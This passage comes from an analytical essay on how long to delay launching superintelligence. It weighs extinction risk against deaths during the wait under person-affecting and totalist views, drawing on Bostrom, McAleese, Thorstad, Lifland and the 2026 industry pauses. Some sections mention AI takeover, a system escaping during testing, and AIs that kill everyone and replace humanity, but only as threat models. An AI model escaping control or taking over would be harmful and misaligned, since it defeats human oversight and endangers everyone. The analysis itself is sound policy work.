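In the comments on the forum version, Jan Kulveit objects that people care about more than years of healthy life. They want their children to be happy, they want to understand the world they live in, and they do not want the world to end. Bostrom replies that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but sees it as one part of a more complex view whose parts are each worth studying separately. He grants that concern for children favours a longer wait, but says that concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one. He would consider the wish for the world not to end in the impersonal analysis, which he has set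 aside.

The forum user habryka calls the person-affecting stance "deeply sociopathic" and argues that it would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answers that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but governments and voters may still care about extinction, and even a little concern can greatly change the launch date. When another commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations, the wait in the worked case rose from eight months to 11 years. With death rates that rise with age, the same sacrifice would allow a wait of about 26 years.

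According to a footnote in the paper, the launch risk can also be read as the expected share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. The same commenter points out that a 97% chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom replies that he called a 97% risk compatible with a longer average life, not acceptable, and that his later models include more factors. He adds that killing people by lottery may be worse than allowing technology to advance, even when the expected outcomes are the same.

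The certain death of 97% of people and a 97% chance of extinction are equivalent only if nothing matters except the expected number of life-years among people alive today. In the first case, about 250 million people would survive and could rebuild the human population. A totalist would therefore much prefer the first case, although many people's first reaction is to prefer the second. Treating the two as equivalent doesn't change the person-affecting calculation, but a launch risk that combines extinction with partial disasters can't be used in a totalist calculation.

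The models also treat death as the worst possible result. The forum user cousin_it argues that AI might do what a few powerful people want and leave everyone else in permanent servitude. The timing formula can easily include this risk if safety work reduces it at the same rate as the risk of extinction. If a tenth of failed launches led to an outcome as bad as a successful launch would be good, the best wait would rise by ln(1.1)/r, or about 11 months when research removes 10% of the risk a year. If that outcome were ten times as bad, the wait would rise by 6.6 years.

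Technical research may not reduce this danger, though, because the AI would be working as its owners intended. In that case, a delay would reduce the danger only if people used the time to prevent anyone from gaining that much power. Even so, the possibility of this outcome makes it less urgent to launch, because the people who died during the wait would have had a worse future to look forward to.

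Another commenter worries that the launch would be postponed forever. If the best wait under the model is three years today, it might still be three years when that time is up, since there will always be a new set of living people with decades left. This does not happen in Bostrom's formula, because the risk falls during the wait. In the worked case, it falls to 18% after one year, already below the threshold for launching.

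A smaller problem arises when the death rate rises with age. People alive today would choose to launch after about nine years, when their death rate had reached roughly 0.93%. But by then many children would have been born, lowering the population's average death rate. If that average were still 0.76%, the people alive then would collectively prefer to wait about two more years. Counting only living people can therefore lead each group to postpone the launch the previous group had planned, though the falling risk keeps the postponements short.

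### Jones's model of growth and extinction risk

Economists have studied a related choice in which AI mainly makes people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The danger continues for as long as the AI runs, whereas in Bostrom's model it comes at a single moment and waiting reduces it.

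The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Suppose running the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction a year and people have 40 years left on average. Each year of running it shortens their expected remaining life by 0.4 years, so the growth has to make the rest of their lives about 1% better to be worth the risk. That is plausible for people who struggle to pay for food and housing, but much less plausible once they are ten times richer, because more income would change little about their lives, while extinction would take away everything they had gained.

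Longer lives do not lose their value in the same way. According to Bostrom, the planner in Jones's model accepts a much greater total risk if AI also reduces death rates. For example, if wealth made each year of life 10% better without extending life, people should accept at most a 9% chance of extinction in exchange. If AI doubled their remaining years without improving them, they could accept up to 50%.

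Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but little progress against ageing should therefore be far more cautious than Bostrom's tables suggest.

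## How much risk a delay removes

At a launch risk of 20%, a year's delay benefits people alive today only if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. The actual reduction, δ, is much harder to estimate than the number of people who die in a year. Death rates come from censuses and death registers, but δ depends on systems that nobody has built and research that nobody has done, so every figure for it is a judgement.

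### Estimates of the yearly reduction

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that each further year of research removes about one percentage point of existential risk from superintelligence. He starts from a 50% chance that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have caused an existential catastrophe. He chose 50% because it lies between two other estimates. He thinks the risk might be 90% or more if nobody had ever worked on preventing a catastrophe, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from AI over this century at about 10%, assuming that humanity will work hard to reduce it. At one point a year, the problem would take about 50 years to solve, but that figure restates McAleese's guess and is not separate evidence for it.

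McAleese accepts an error of up to a factor of ten because he wants to compare AI with dangers such as asteroids, which are thousands of times smaller. An error that large could change whether a delay benefits people alive today. At a 50% launch risk, they benefit only if delay lowers the risk by more than 0.38 percentage points a year. His estimate of one point a year is well above that threshold, but a tenth of his estimate would fall below it. If his figures were exactly right, a wait of about 26 years would maximize the number of people alive today who reach a safe launch. By then the risk would have fallen to 24%, and the share of them who died each year and so missed a successful launch would have risen to one percentage point, the same amount by which a year of research lowers the risk.

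Risk can fall steadily in expectation even if most years bring no visible progress. Suppose AI will be safe only once researchers find a particular method, and they are equally likely to find it in any of the next 50 years. Each year of delay then removes a fiftieth of the original risk in expectation.

Other estimates are rougher. Some proponents of a pause think that five well-timed years, or even fewer, would about halve the risk, because they would allow far more safety work in total. Some opponents doubt that any delay, however long or well timed, would reduce it more than slightly. Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk depends on developers using the time to improve alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

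Because "tiny" and "greatly" are not quantified, the table below uses assumed values of 1% of the risk each year for "tiny" and half the risk in two years for "greatly". McAleese's one point a year appears as 2% of the starting risk, and claims about several years appear as yearly averages.

| Assumed effect of delay | Points a year at a 5% launch risk | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years halve the risk | 1.3 | 5 | 12.5 |
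| Five years halve the risk | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Each year removes 2% of the starting risk | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Each year removes 1% of the risk | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Smallest reduction that justifies a year's wait | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

At a launch risk of 50%, even the sceptical estimate of how much risk a delay removes is enough to justify waiting a year, but at 5% only the most optimistic estimate is. Between those levels, the case for waiting depends more on which estimate is right. For example, a five-year delay that halves the risk is justified whenever the launch risk is above about 7%.

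If McAleese's figure means that each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point regardless of the starting risk, a year's delay is worthwhile at all three levels, not only at 50%.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, RogerDearnaley recalls that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at 15% to 25%. If the risk starts at 20%, a two-year wait has to remove about 1.2 percentage points, or 6% of the risk, to be worthwhile. The wait would therefore be worthwhile even if "greatly" is quite an exaggeration.

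These comparisons treat every estimate as an estimate of extinction risk, but Amodei's and McAleese's also include other outcomes. If a delay mostly prevented cyberattacks and other disasters that humanity would survive, δ would be smaller than the table suggests.

### What surveys can show

In the surveys that McAleese cites, experts estimated the size of the risk but not how a later launch would change it. In a 2014 survey, their average estimate was an 18% chance that AI able to do most human jobs would cause an existential catastrophe. In another, the median estimate was a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

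One can calculate a value of δ from such figures, but not a reliable one. McAleese's 50% for a launch in 2022 is 40 points higher than Ord's 10% for the century. In 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2041, and spreading the 40 points over those 19 years gives a fall of about two points a year. But the two risk estimates come from different people, and Ord's is lower partly because superintelligence might not arrive this century.

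A more useful survey would ask the same experts how risky a launch would be in, say, 2028 and 2033, with the same developers in charge. Asking for the risk "if there is a pause" would not be enough, because a world that agreed to pause would probably be more careful in other ways too. The experts' answers would then combine the effects of that care with the effects of the delay.

### Careful engineering or new discoveries

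People disagree about δ partly because they disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the extra time for alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), testing, and what he calls "operational excellence". If the danger comes mainly from haste, a year's delay could remove a lot of it, because developers already know roughly what to do.

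The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that sloppy developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build much more powerful AI safely. If the danger comes from a scientific problem that nobody knows how to solve, a year of careful work on existing methods might change little.

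Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also thinks the problem is far from solved. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

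Lifland's view is compatible with Amodei's claim about an extra year or two. A two-year delay might lower the risk from 20% to 10%, which would be a great reduction even though the remaining risk would not be very small. That would be enough to justify the delay for people alive today, because their average chance of reaching a safe launch would rise from 80% to about 89%. Further delay could still be worthwhile, but the first two years would be worthwhile even if researchers never solved the whole problem.

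### Early and late pauses

A year of delay may remove more risk at one time than at another. Amodei thinks that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Amodei had an interest in this conclusion because he was running an AI company in 2023, but his argument can be judged on its merits.

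McAleese gave similar reasons in 2022. As superintelligence gets closer, researchers can be more confident that they are studying the techniques it will use, so their experiments are less likely to turn out to be irrelevant. More capable models may also understand instructions better, which could make them easier to align. But researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, so later years may yield less. The field is also growing, though a larger group may get less done per person. McAleese guesses that these effects roughly cancel out and leave a steady rate of progress.

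Bostrom expects work to reduce risk much faster once the AI system exists. In his phase model, a year of research before that point lowers a 20% risk by one percentage point, while the first year of work on the finished system lowers it by about nine. He assumed these rates, and nobody can check them until such a system exists.

If he is even roughly right, people who can delay for only a limited time should save most of that time for the end. A developer with a one-year lead can use it only once. Two people with the same moral views and the same estimate of the launch risk could therefore disagree about a pause today, because one of them thinks the year would be more useful later.

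Waiting for the best moment is also dangerous. Someone could steal a finished system, or it could escape during testing. Developers might also fail to recognise the moment. If AI systems are doing much of the work of building their successors, they might go from manageable to dangerous within weeks, before anyone agrees to stop.

An early pause could also be useful even if researchers learned almost nothing during it. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about negotiating a slowdown. If that led to an agreement, the early pause would make a longer and more useful one possible later.

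### How a delay could raise the risk

A pause by one careful developer might only let a less careful one launch first. RogerDearnaley illustrates the problem with a company that has about an 80% chance of success if it moves quickly, while its rivals would have only 60%. Suppose that a year of research would lower the careful company's launch risk from 20% to 18%, while a rival's would stay at 40%. If s is the chance that the pause lets the rival launch first, the overall risk after the pause is

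18% + 22s percentage points.

The pause lowers the risk only if s is below about 9%. To be worthwhile for people alive today, it has to lower the risk by 0.61 points, which requires s to be below about 6%. That leaves little room for a company with close competitors. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

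The Indian Express reports that Amodei therefore insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. If these measures held rivals back, they would lower s and make a longer pause worthwhile. Because the American lead is short, Lifland concludes that a slowdown long enough to make the risk very small probably requires an international agreement.

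thezvi thinks that the United States has a larger lead than Amodei suggests, and that the danger of losing it is manageable. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. Someone who answered yes would be objecting only to a high s. Someone who answered no would need another argument, such as the deaths during the wait or a belief that further research would achieve little.

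A pause that everyone observed could still raise the risk if computing power accumulated in the meantime, which McAleese calls a "hardware overhang". Suppose governments banned training larger models but factories kept making chips. When the ban ended, developers could use all the chips made during it at once, and might jump straight from today's models to far more capable ones. Safety researchers would miss the chance to study the systems in between. A two-year pause could then leave them with less time at the dangerous stage than they would have had without it.

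Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research and development than block models above a certain level of capability. Such limits would also slow the search for better algorithms. But these limits would not stop chips from piling up unless an agreement also covered chip production.

A war or a political crisis during the delay might also put less careful people in control of AI. If such a shock had a 1% chance of happening each year and would raise the launch risk by 20 points, each year of delay would add 0.2 points of risk. From a starting risk of 20%, that increase would cancel a tenth of the benefit of research that removed 10% of the risk a year, and the whole benefit if research removed only 1%.

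Delay could also postpone some protection. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, persist during a delay, although they add to the overall risk of extinction rather than to the launch risk.

### The pauses of 2026

The slowdowns that AI companies chose in 2026 were much shorter than those in the models. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. RogerDearnaley says OpenAI also had to slow down by about six weeks in the autumn because of safety problems.

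Anthropic later delayed the training of its next model by six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

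About 2.4 million people die in 14 days, or 0.03% of everyone alive. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, a 14-day delay to a launch with a 20% risk would have to lower the risk by about 0.02 percentage points. But a company that stops one part of its work for two weeks might delay superintelligence by less than two weeks, because its other research continues, or by more, because it repeats the wait for each new model.

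Lifland and his colleagues have tried to model the difference. They estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research and development continue during it, though they think the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic kept its 14-day waiting period throughout the phase of rapid progress, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland and his colleagues expect to postpone such AI by three and a half to five months.

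| Measure | Estimated delay | Deaths in that time | Reduction needed at a 20% launch risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days | 0.3 to 0.5 million | 0.003 to 0.005 points |
| 14-day waiting period | 4 weeks | 4.8 million | 0.05 points |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 18 to 26 million | 0.18 to 0.25 points |

The last two columns assume that a safe launch would be delayed by the same amount and would prevent all the deaths. Lifland stresses that his estimates for the longer waiting period are highly uncertain. Even so, the six-week delay seems to do little harm to people alive today, because the benefits of AI arrive only a few days later. Anthropic gets more than a month to improve security and alignment before it trains the model.

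Critics mostly object that such measures are too small to help. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly, so 14 days for each would add 84 days. He had earlier compared the race to superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. This comparison suggests that a small slowdown may remove hardly any risk, while stopping would remove a great deal.

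Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic slowed down. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The blog accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had finished one round of initial training and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages anyway. In that case, the delay would have caused almost no deaths, but it might not have produced any extra safety work either.

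Lotz reports the length and purpose of the delay but gives no estimate of how much it lowered the risk. Outside evaluators could test whether intruders can still copy the weights, or whether the new model misbehaves less often than the last one. These tests could show that the delay was useful, but they would not measure δ. At a 20% launch risk, the six-week delay has to lower the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 25,000 to be worthwhile for people alive today, and no existing test could detect such a small change.

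## How much is at stake on totalism

Reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 25,000 saves about 330,000 of the people alive today, in expectation. It also makes it slightly more likely that people will live after them, which only a totalist counts as a benefit. The size of that benefit depends on how long humanity would last, how many people would be alive at any one time, and how good their lives would be.

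The stake ratio, K, is the value of the whole future if AI goes well, divided by the part of that value that goes to people alive today. If K is 1, extinction is equally bad on totalism and on the person-affecting view. If K is 1,000, extinction is a thousand times as bad on totalism, and even a small credence in totalism can justify a delay.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom gave the best-known argument for a very large K in 2003. A spacefaring civilisation could support people with the energy from stars that now goes unused. He assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10^13 (ten trillion) stars and that each could support ten billion people, so 10^23 people could be alive at once. Every second of delay in settling these stars would then mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. He called this loss "astronomical waste" and put it at about 10^29 lives a second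 if people could also live as computer simulations.

Bostrom still concluded that a totalist should accept delay if it makes extinction less likely, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of that time, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of it, or ten million years of delay. The figure is higher for a longer future, which is why Bostrom wrote *over* ten million years. In the one-year example, waiting reduces the risk by half a point, which on these assumptions is worth about five million years of delay.

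The argument also applies to less strict forms of totalism that value friendship, achievement or beauty as well as happiness, as long as they hold that more of these things is better and that it doesn't matter much when they happen.

Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view in 2003. If nobody alive would live to see the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this very important, but comparable in importance to world poverty and disease. But he thought it unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance to some present people living long enough to benefit. Those people might gain billions of years of life, which would give them a huge interest in both safety and speed.

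He said only that the answer for moral views that mix utilitarian and other elements depends on what one adds. Splitting credence between two complete views is a different kind of mixture, and we can calculate the answer for it once we know K.

### A modest estimate

K can be large even if nobody ever leaves Earth. Suppose that 10^16 people will live after a successful launch, each for about 80 years, for a total of 8 × 10^17 life-years. A population of one billion, about an eighth of today's, would produce that many people in 800 million years. If the 8.2 billion people alive today each live another 1,400 years, their total is about 1.15 × 10^13 life-years. Dividing the first total by the second gives a K of about 70,000.

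With Bostrom's figure of 10^23 people living among the stars for a billion years, the same method gives a K of about 10^19. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 100 trillion, and most of the difference comes from whether people settle other stars.

K also depends on how long AI lets people alive today live. If they live only 60 more years on average, the modest estimate rises from 70,000 to about 1.6 million. If they live for a million years each, it falls to about 100. K shrinks as their lives get longer because they would live through a larger part of the future themselves.

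All these figures are based on the assumptions that a year of life is equally good whoever lives it and that the future would be that long. Critics dispute the second assumption.

### If the future stays dangerous

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high should expect a short future. His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same chance of ending in extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

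v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% a century, and almost a thousand centuries if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that people can reduce the risk in this century alone. In the model, removing a fraction f of that risk is worth fv, however large the risk was. Halving a 20% risk lowers the probability of extinction ten times as much as halving a 2% risk, but the expected future it protects is a tenth as long. Eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth only one more century of human life. If the risk is 20%, reducing it by one percentage point is worth about five years, compared with Bostrom's ten million.

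The same reasoning can be used to estimate K. Let h be the yearly risk of extinction after a successful launch, and m the yearly death rate from other causes, which is 1/1,400 if people live 1,400 years on average. Humanity then lasts 1/h years on average, and a person alive today lasts 1/(m + h). If the population stays constant, K is the ratio of the two:

K = 1 + m/h.

| Risk of extinction per century after the launch | Average length of the human future | K |
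|---|---|---|
| 20% | 450 years | 1.3 |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 8 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 72 |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 715 |

A K of 70,000 would require a risk of about one in a million per century. At a risk of 20%, totalism and the person-affecting view nearly agree, because few people would ever live beyond those already alive. But even a K of 1.3 can change a close decision. In the one-year example, it lowers the reduction needed to justify waiting from 0.61 to about 0.46 percentage points, so a totalist would still wait for the half-point reduction.

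Discounting well-being just because it comes later has the same effect as risk. At 1% a year, the same formula gives a K of about 1.07, even if humanity never died out. Thorstad notes that many philosophers find this discounting hard to justify, but his argument doesn't need it, because a high risk already makes distant benefits unlikely.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model. In one, each century is more valuable than the last, perhaps because the population grows. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, so that the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as this one, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth half a century of life at its present value, up from a tenth of a century without growth. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same reduction is worth 4.5 centuries, or 495 if the risk is 2% instead of 20%. Lowering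 the risk in every future century by a tenth, which few policies could do, is worth only five ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20% and value doesn't grow.

### Could the danger pass?

The most important change is to let the risk fall after a dangerous period. Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls this period the "time of perils". Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the later risk is 0.01%, it is worth 160. (The paper's text gives 160 for the first case, but its formula and table give 16.) If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century with either later risk, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

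Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but they rarely explain how this would make extinction thousands of times less likely. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety, as some have done on pollution. Thorstad replies that new technology causes most of the danger, and that countries tend to leave others to pay for global safety. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence. Ord puts the natural risk at only one in 10,000 for the next century, and the total risk at one in six.

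A footnote in the paper sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, which is the possibility that matters most for deciding when to launch AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, suggests that a benign superintelligence with no serious rival might neutralise the other existential risks. It also points out that the transition to superintelligence happens only once, so if humanity survives it, that particular danger is over.

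Thorstad's argument therefore applies less strongly to a high launch risk than to a high risk in general. Someone can think that a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone without thinking that each later century will be as dangerous. But for K to be large, the AI would also have to keep people safe from engineered diseases, wars and other AI systems for hundreds of thousands of years after a successful launch.

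The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. The largest estimates of the stakes require that risk is high now, falls within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and then stays low for a million or a billion years. He sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability near 1%, and thinks its supporters need to argue for that number. Otherwise anyone could invent a story with enormous stakes, such as a dictator who tortures everyone for ages, and demand that it get a 1% probability too.

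In a comment on the post, Chappell replies that people can reasonably disagree about which claims need more support. He thinks Thorstad is far too confident in some of his own assumptions, such as the assumption that people could not settle other stars within two thousand years.

To see how this disagreement affects K, suppose a successful launch leads to one of two futures. In one, 10^16 people live on a safe Earth, and in the other, a constant population of 8.2 billion faces a 20% risk every century. K is the average total years of life across the two futures divided by the average years that go to people alive today.

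| Probability of the long, safe future | K |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 290 |
| 1% | 2,800 |
| 10% | 22,000 |
| 100% | 70,000 |

Chappell is right that K can be large even if a long future is unlikely. At a probability of 1%, thousands of times as much is still at stake on totalism as on the person-affecting view. But Thorstad is right that this probability needs an argument, because K is close to 1 if the probability is below about one in a million.

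Larger futures make even tiny probabilities matter. With 10^23 people living among the stars for a billion years, a probability of 10^-15 would give a K of about 36,000. Many people distrust reasoning that lets such an unlikely possibility settle a decision. One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but Reflective Altruism cites proposed thresholds from one in 100,000 down to 5 × 10^-16, and the lowest would not exclude this case. The modest estimate of K = 2,800 avoids most of the problem because it relies on a 1% chance and a population that never leaves Earth.

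### If AIs replace humanity

K also depends on the assumption that nothing of value follows human extinction. That might well be true if an asteroid killed all complex life, but an AI that killed everyone could build its own civilisation, whose members might have experiences and preferences that matter morally. Some opponents of delay argue that a totalist should count these lives too, since totalism gives no special weight to human beings. On this argument, AI takeover would be a catastrophe for the people it killed, but its effect on the long-term future would be more like that of one generation replacing another.

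Let a be the share of the later value that AI successors would retain. People alive today lose everything if the launch fails, but the rest of the future loses only a fraction 1 − a of its value. The effective stake ratio is therefore

1 + (1 − a)(K − 1).

| Share of later value retained | Effective stake ratio if K is 70,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70,000 |
| 50% | 35,000 |
| 90% | 7,000 |
| 99% | 700 |
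| 99.9% | 71 |
| 100% | 1 |

AI successors would have to be almost exactly as valuable as human ones to remove most of totalism's extra reason for caution. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be worthless or just as good as people should set a to 50%, which leaves a ratio of 35,000. But if K is only 8, retaining half the value reduces the ratio to 4.5, and retaining 90% reduces it to 1.7. The argument about AI successors therefore weakens the totalist case for caution most when combined with Thorstad's argument.

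Its defenders can also argue that *a* could exceed 100%. AIs might live better lives than people, or support many more of them with the same resources. If AIs were even slightly better than people for the long-term future, a totalist with a *K* of 70,000 would have no reason to prefer human survival. The defenders say it is arbitrary to assume that AI civilisations would be worse, since nobody knows what they would be like.

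That uncertainty does not make a equal to 100%, though. If there is a 20% chance that the AIs would have no experiences, they would have to be 25% better than people on average in the remaining cases to make up for it. People who accept the argument need some reason to expect this.

The most common reply is that it is an open question whether machines can be conscious, and whether goal-directed behaviour involves preferences that matter morally. Defenders answer that many people who worry about AI accept theories on which the right computations are enough for consciousness. They add that the usual argument that AI is dangerous involves sophisticated agents with goals of their own. But an AI can pursue goals effectively without feeling anything, so having goals is little evidence of consciousness.

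Another reply is that conscious AIs might not care about what makes life good. Human generations disagree about a lot, but they share genes and much of their culture, and each one brings up the next. An AI that has just killed everyone would have shown that it lacks at least one important human value. Defenders of AI successors say that developers train AIs on human writing, which may pass on more human values than people expect, and that preferring human values because they are human is like preferring the values of one's own country.

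The last point works only against people who value human beings as such. A totalist could instead object that an AI indifferent to well-being would have little reason to create much of it, and might fill the galaxy with factories and hardly any minds. That seems a more serious worry than the nature of the successors' bodies or brains, and it makes a value of *a* close to 100% hard to defend.

### Why a totalist does not wait forever

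Even with an enormous K, a totalist should eventually launch, because a war, an engineered disease or some other disaster could destroy humanity during the wait, and a safe superintelligence might have prevented it. The background risk, b, is the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from causes other than the AI launch. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the century at one in six in total and one in ten from AI, which implies that b is a little under 0.1% a year.

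In a simple model of this choice, a safe launch ends all the background risk and a failed launch ends humanity. The chance of reaching a good future by launching after t years is

e^(−bt) × (1 − launch risk after t years).

The first factor falls by a proportion b each year, and the second rises as research makes a launch safer. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the second factor rises by a proportion greater than b. If the launch risk is 20% and b is 0.1%, the year must reduce the risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points, which is 0.1% of the 80% chance of a safe launch. For people alive today, the threshold is 0.61 points, because their yearly death rate replaces b.

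The rule does not include K. If someone cares only about whether humanity reaches a good future, making that future a thousand times larger multiplies the value of launching now and of launching later by the same factor. The time lost through delay also has negligible value, about one part in 800 million per year on the modest estimate.

If research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, a totalist should launch when the risk has fallen to b/(b + r), where r is the continuous rate of progress from Bostrom's timing formula. If that share is 10% and b is 0.1%, the threshold is about 0.9%, and a launch risk that starts at 20% takes 29 years to fall that far. If progress stopped while the risk was still above the threshold, a totalist would launch then, even at a considerable risk, because a constant background risk would eventually destroy humanity anyway.

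The risk level at which a totalist should launch depends on the value of AI successors. If they would retain half the value of the future, and other disasters would leave nothing, that level is about 1.9%. If they would retain 90%, it rises to 9.4%.

Under this rule, the acceptable launch risk also depends on who is deciding. A government might put its own chance of being destroyed at 1% a year, even though humanity as a whole was much safer. At the same rate of safety progress, it would be willing to launch once the risk fell to about 8.7%. Sharing a new safety technique with that government could then backfire. If the technique cut the launch risk from 12% to 8%, the government might launch at once, when it would have been better for humanity to use the technique and keep waiting.

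Background risk is a reason to launch only to the extent that AI would remove it. If a successful launch left people just as exposed to war and disease as before, they would face those dangers whether they waited or not. This limits the case for speed that a follower of Thorstad can make. Persistent danger makes K small, but it also means that AI offers little protection, so a totalist who expects such danger has less to gain from an early launch as well as less to lose from a failed one.

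Some people use the background risk to make a stronger case for speed. If the danger at any time depended only on how advanced technology was, slowing down would keep humanity at each dangerous stage for longer and make extinction more likely in the long run. That may be true of some risks from existing weapons, but it isn't true of a launch risk that falls as researchers get more time, which is the only kind of risk that gives anyone a reason to delay.

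## The formula for the break-even credence

To decide whether to wait, someone undecided between totalism and the person-affecting view needs to know the stake ratio, K, and their credence in totalism, c, as well as the launch risk, the death rate and the effect of a year's research.

### Deriving the formula

Let 1 stand for the value of a safe launch that everyone alive today lives to see, counting only the benefit to them. As in the calculation of the one-year threshold, waiting changes the value on the person-affecting view by

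(1 − d)δ − d(1 − p).

The first term is the gain from a safer launch, and the second is the loss from deaths during the year.

Totalism counts the same gain and the same loss. It also counts everyone who would live later, whose lives are together worth K − 1 on this scale. Waiting raises the chance that they will live at all by δ, which adds

(K − 1)δ.

Because the first expression is the same on both views, it enters the average in full, whatever the credences. The second belongs only to totalism, so it gets the weight c. The expected choiceworthiness of waiting, minus that of launching now, is

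(1 − d)δ − d(1 − p) + c(K − 1)δ.

Setting this to zero and solving for c gives the break-even credence:

c* = [d(1 − p)/δ − (1 − d)] / (K − 1).

Since d is less than 1%, we can replace 1 − d with 1:

c* ≈ [d(1 − p)/δ − 1] / (K − 1).

The fraction d(1 − p)/δ is the number of people who miss a safe launch because they die during the wait, divided by the number whom the lower risk saves. In the one-year example these were 50 million and 41 million, a ratio of about 1.22. The excess over 1, about 0.22, is the net loss to people alive today for each unit of benefit, and the benefit to later generations has to make up for it. A credence in totalism of 0.02% is enough if K is 1,000, but the credence has to be nearly three quarters if K is only 1.3, as it would be if the future stayed very dangerous.

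### How the break-even credence varies

The table keeps the death share of 0.76% and the launch risk of 20%, and varies the other two inputs.

| Reduction in launch risk from a year's delay | c* if K is 10 | c* if K is 1,000 | c* if K is one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2% | 0.02% | 0.00002% |
| 0.1 points | 56% | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| 0.01 points | Over 100% | 6% | 0.006% |
| 0.001 points | Over 100% | 61% | 0.06% |

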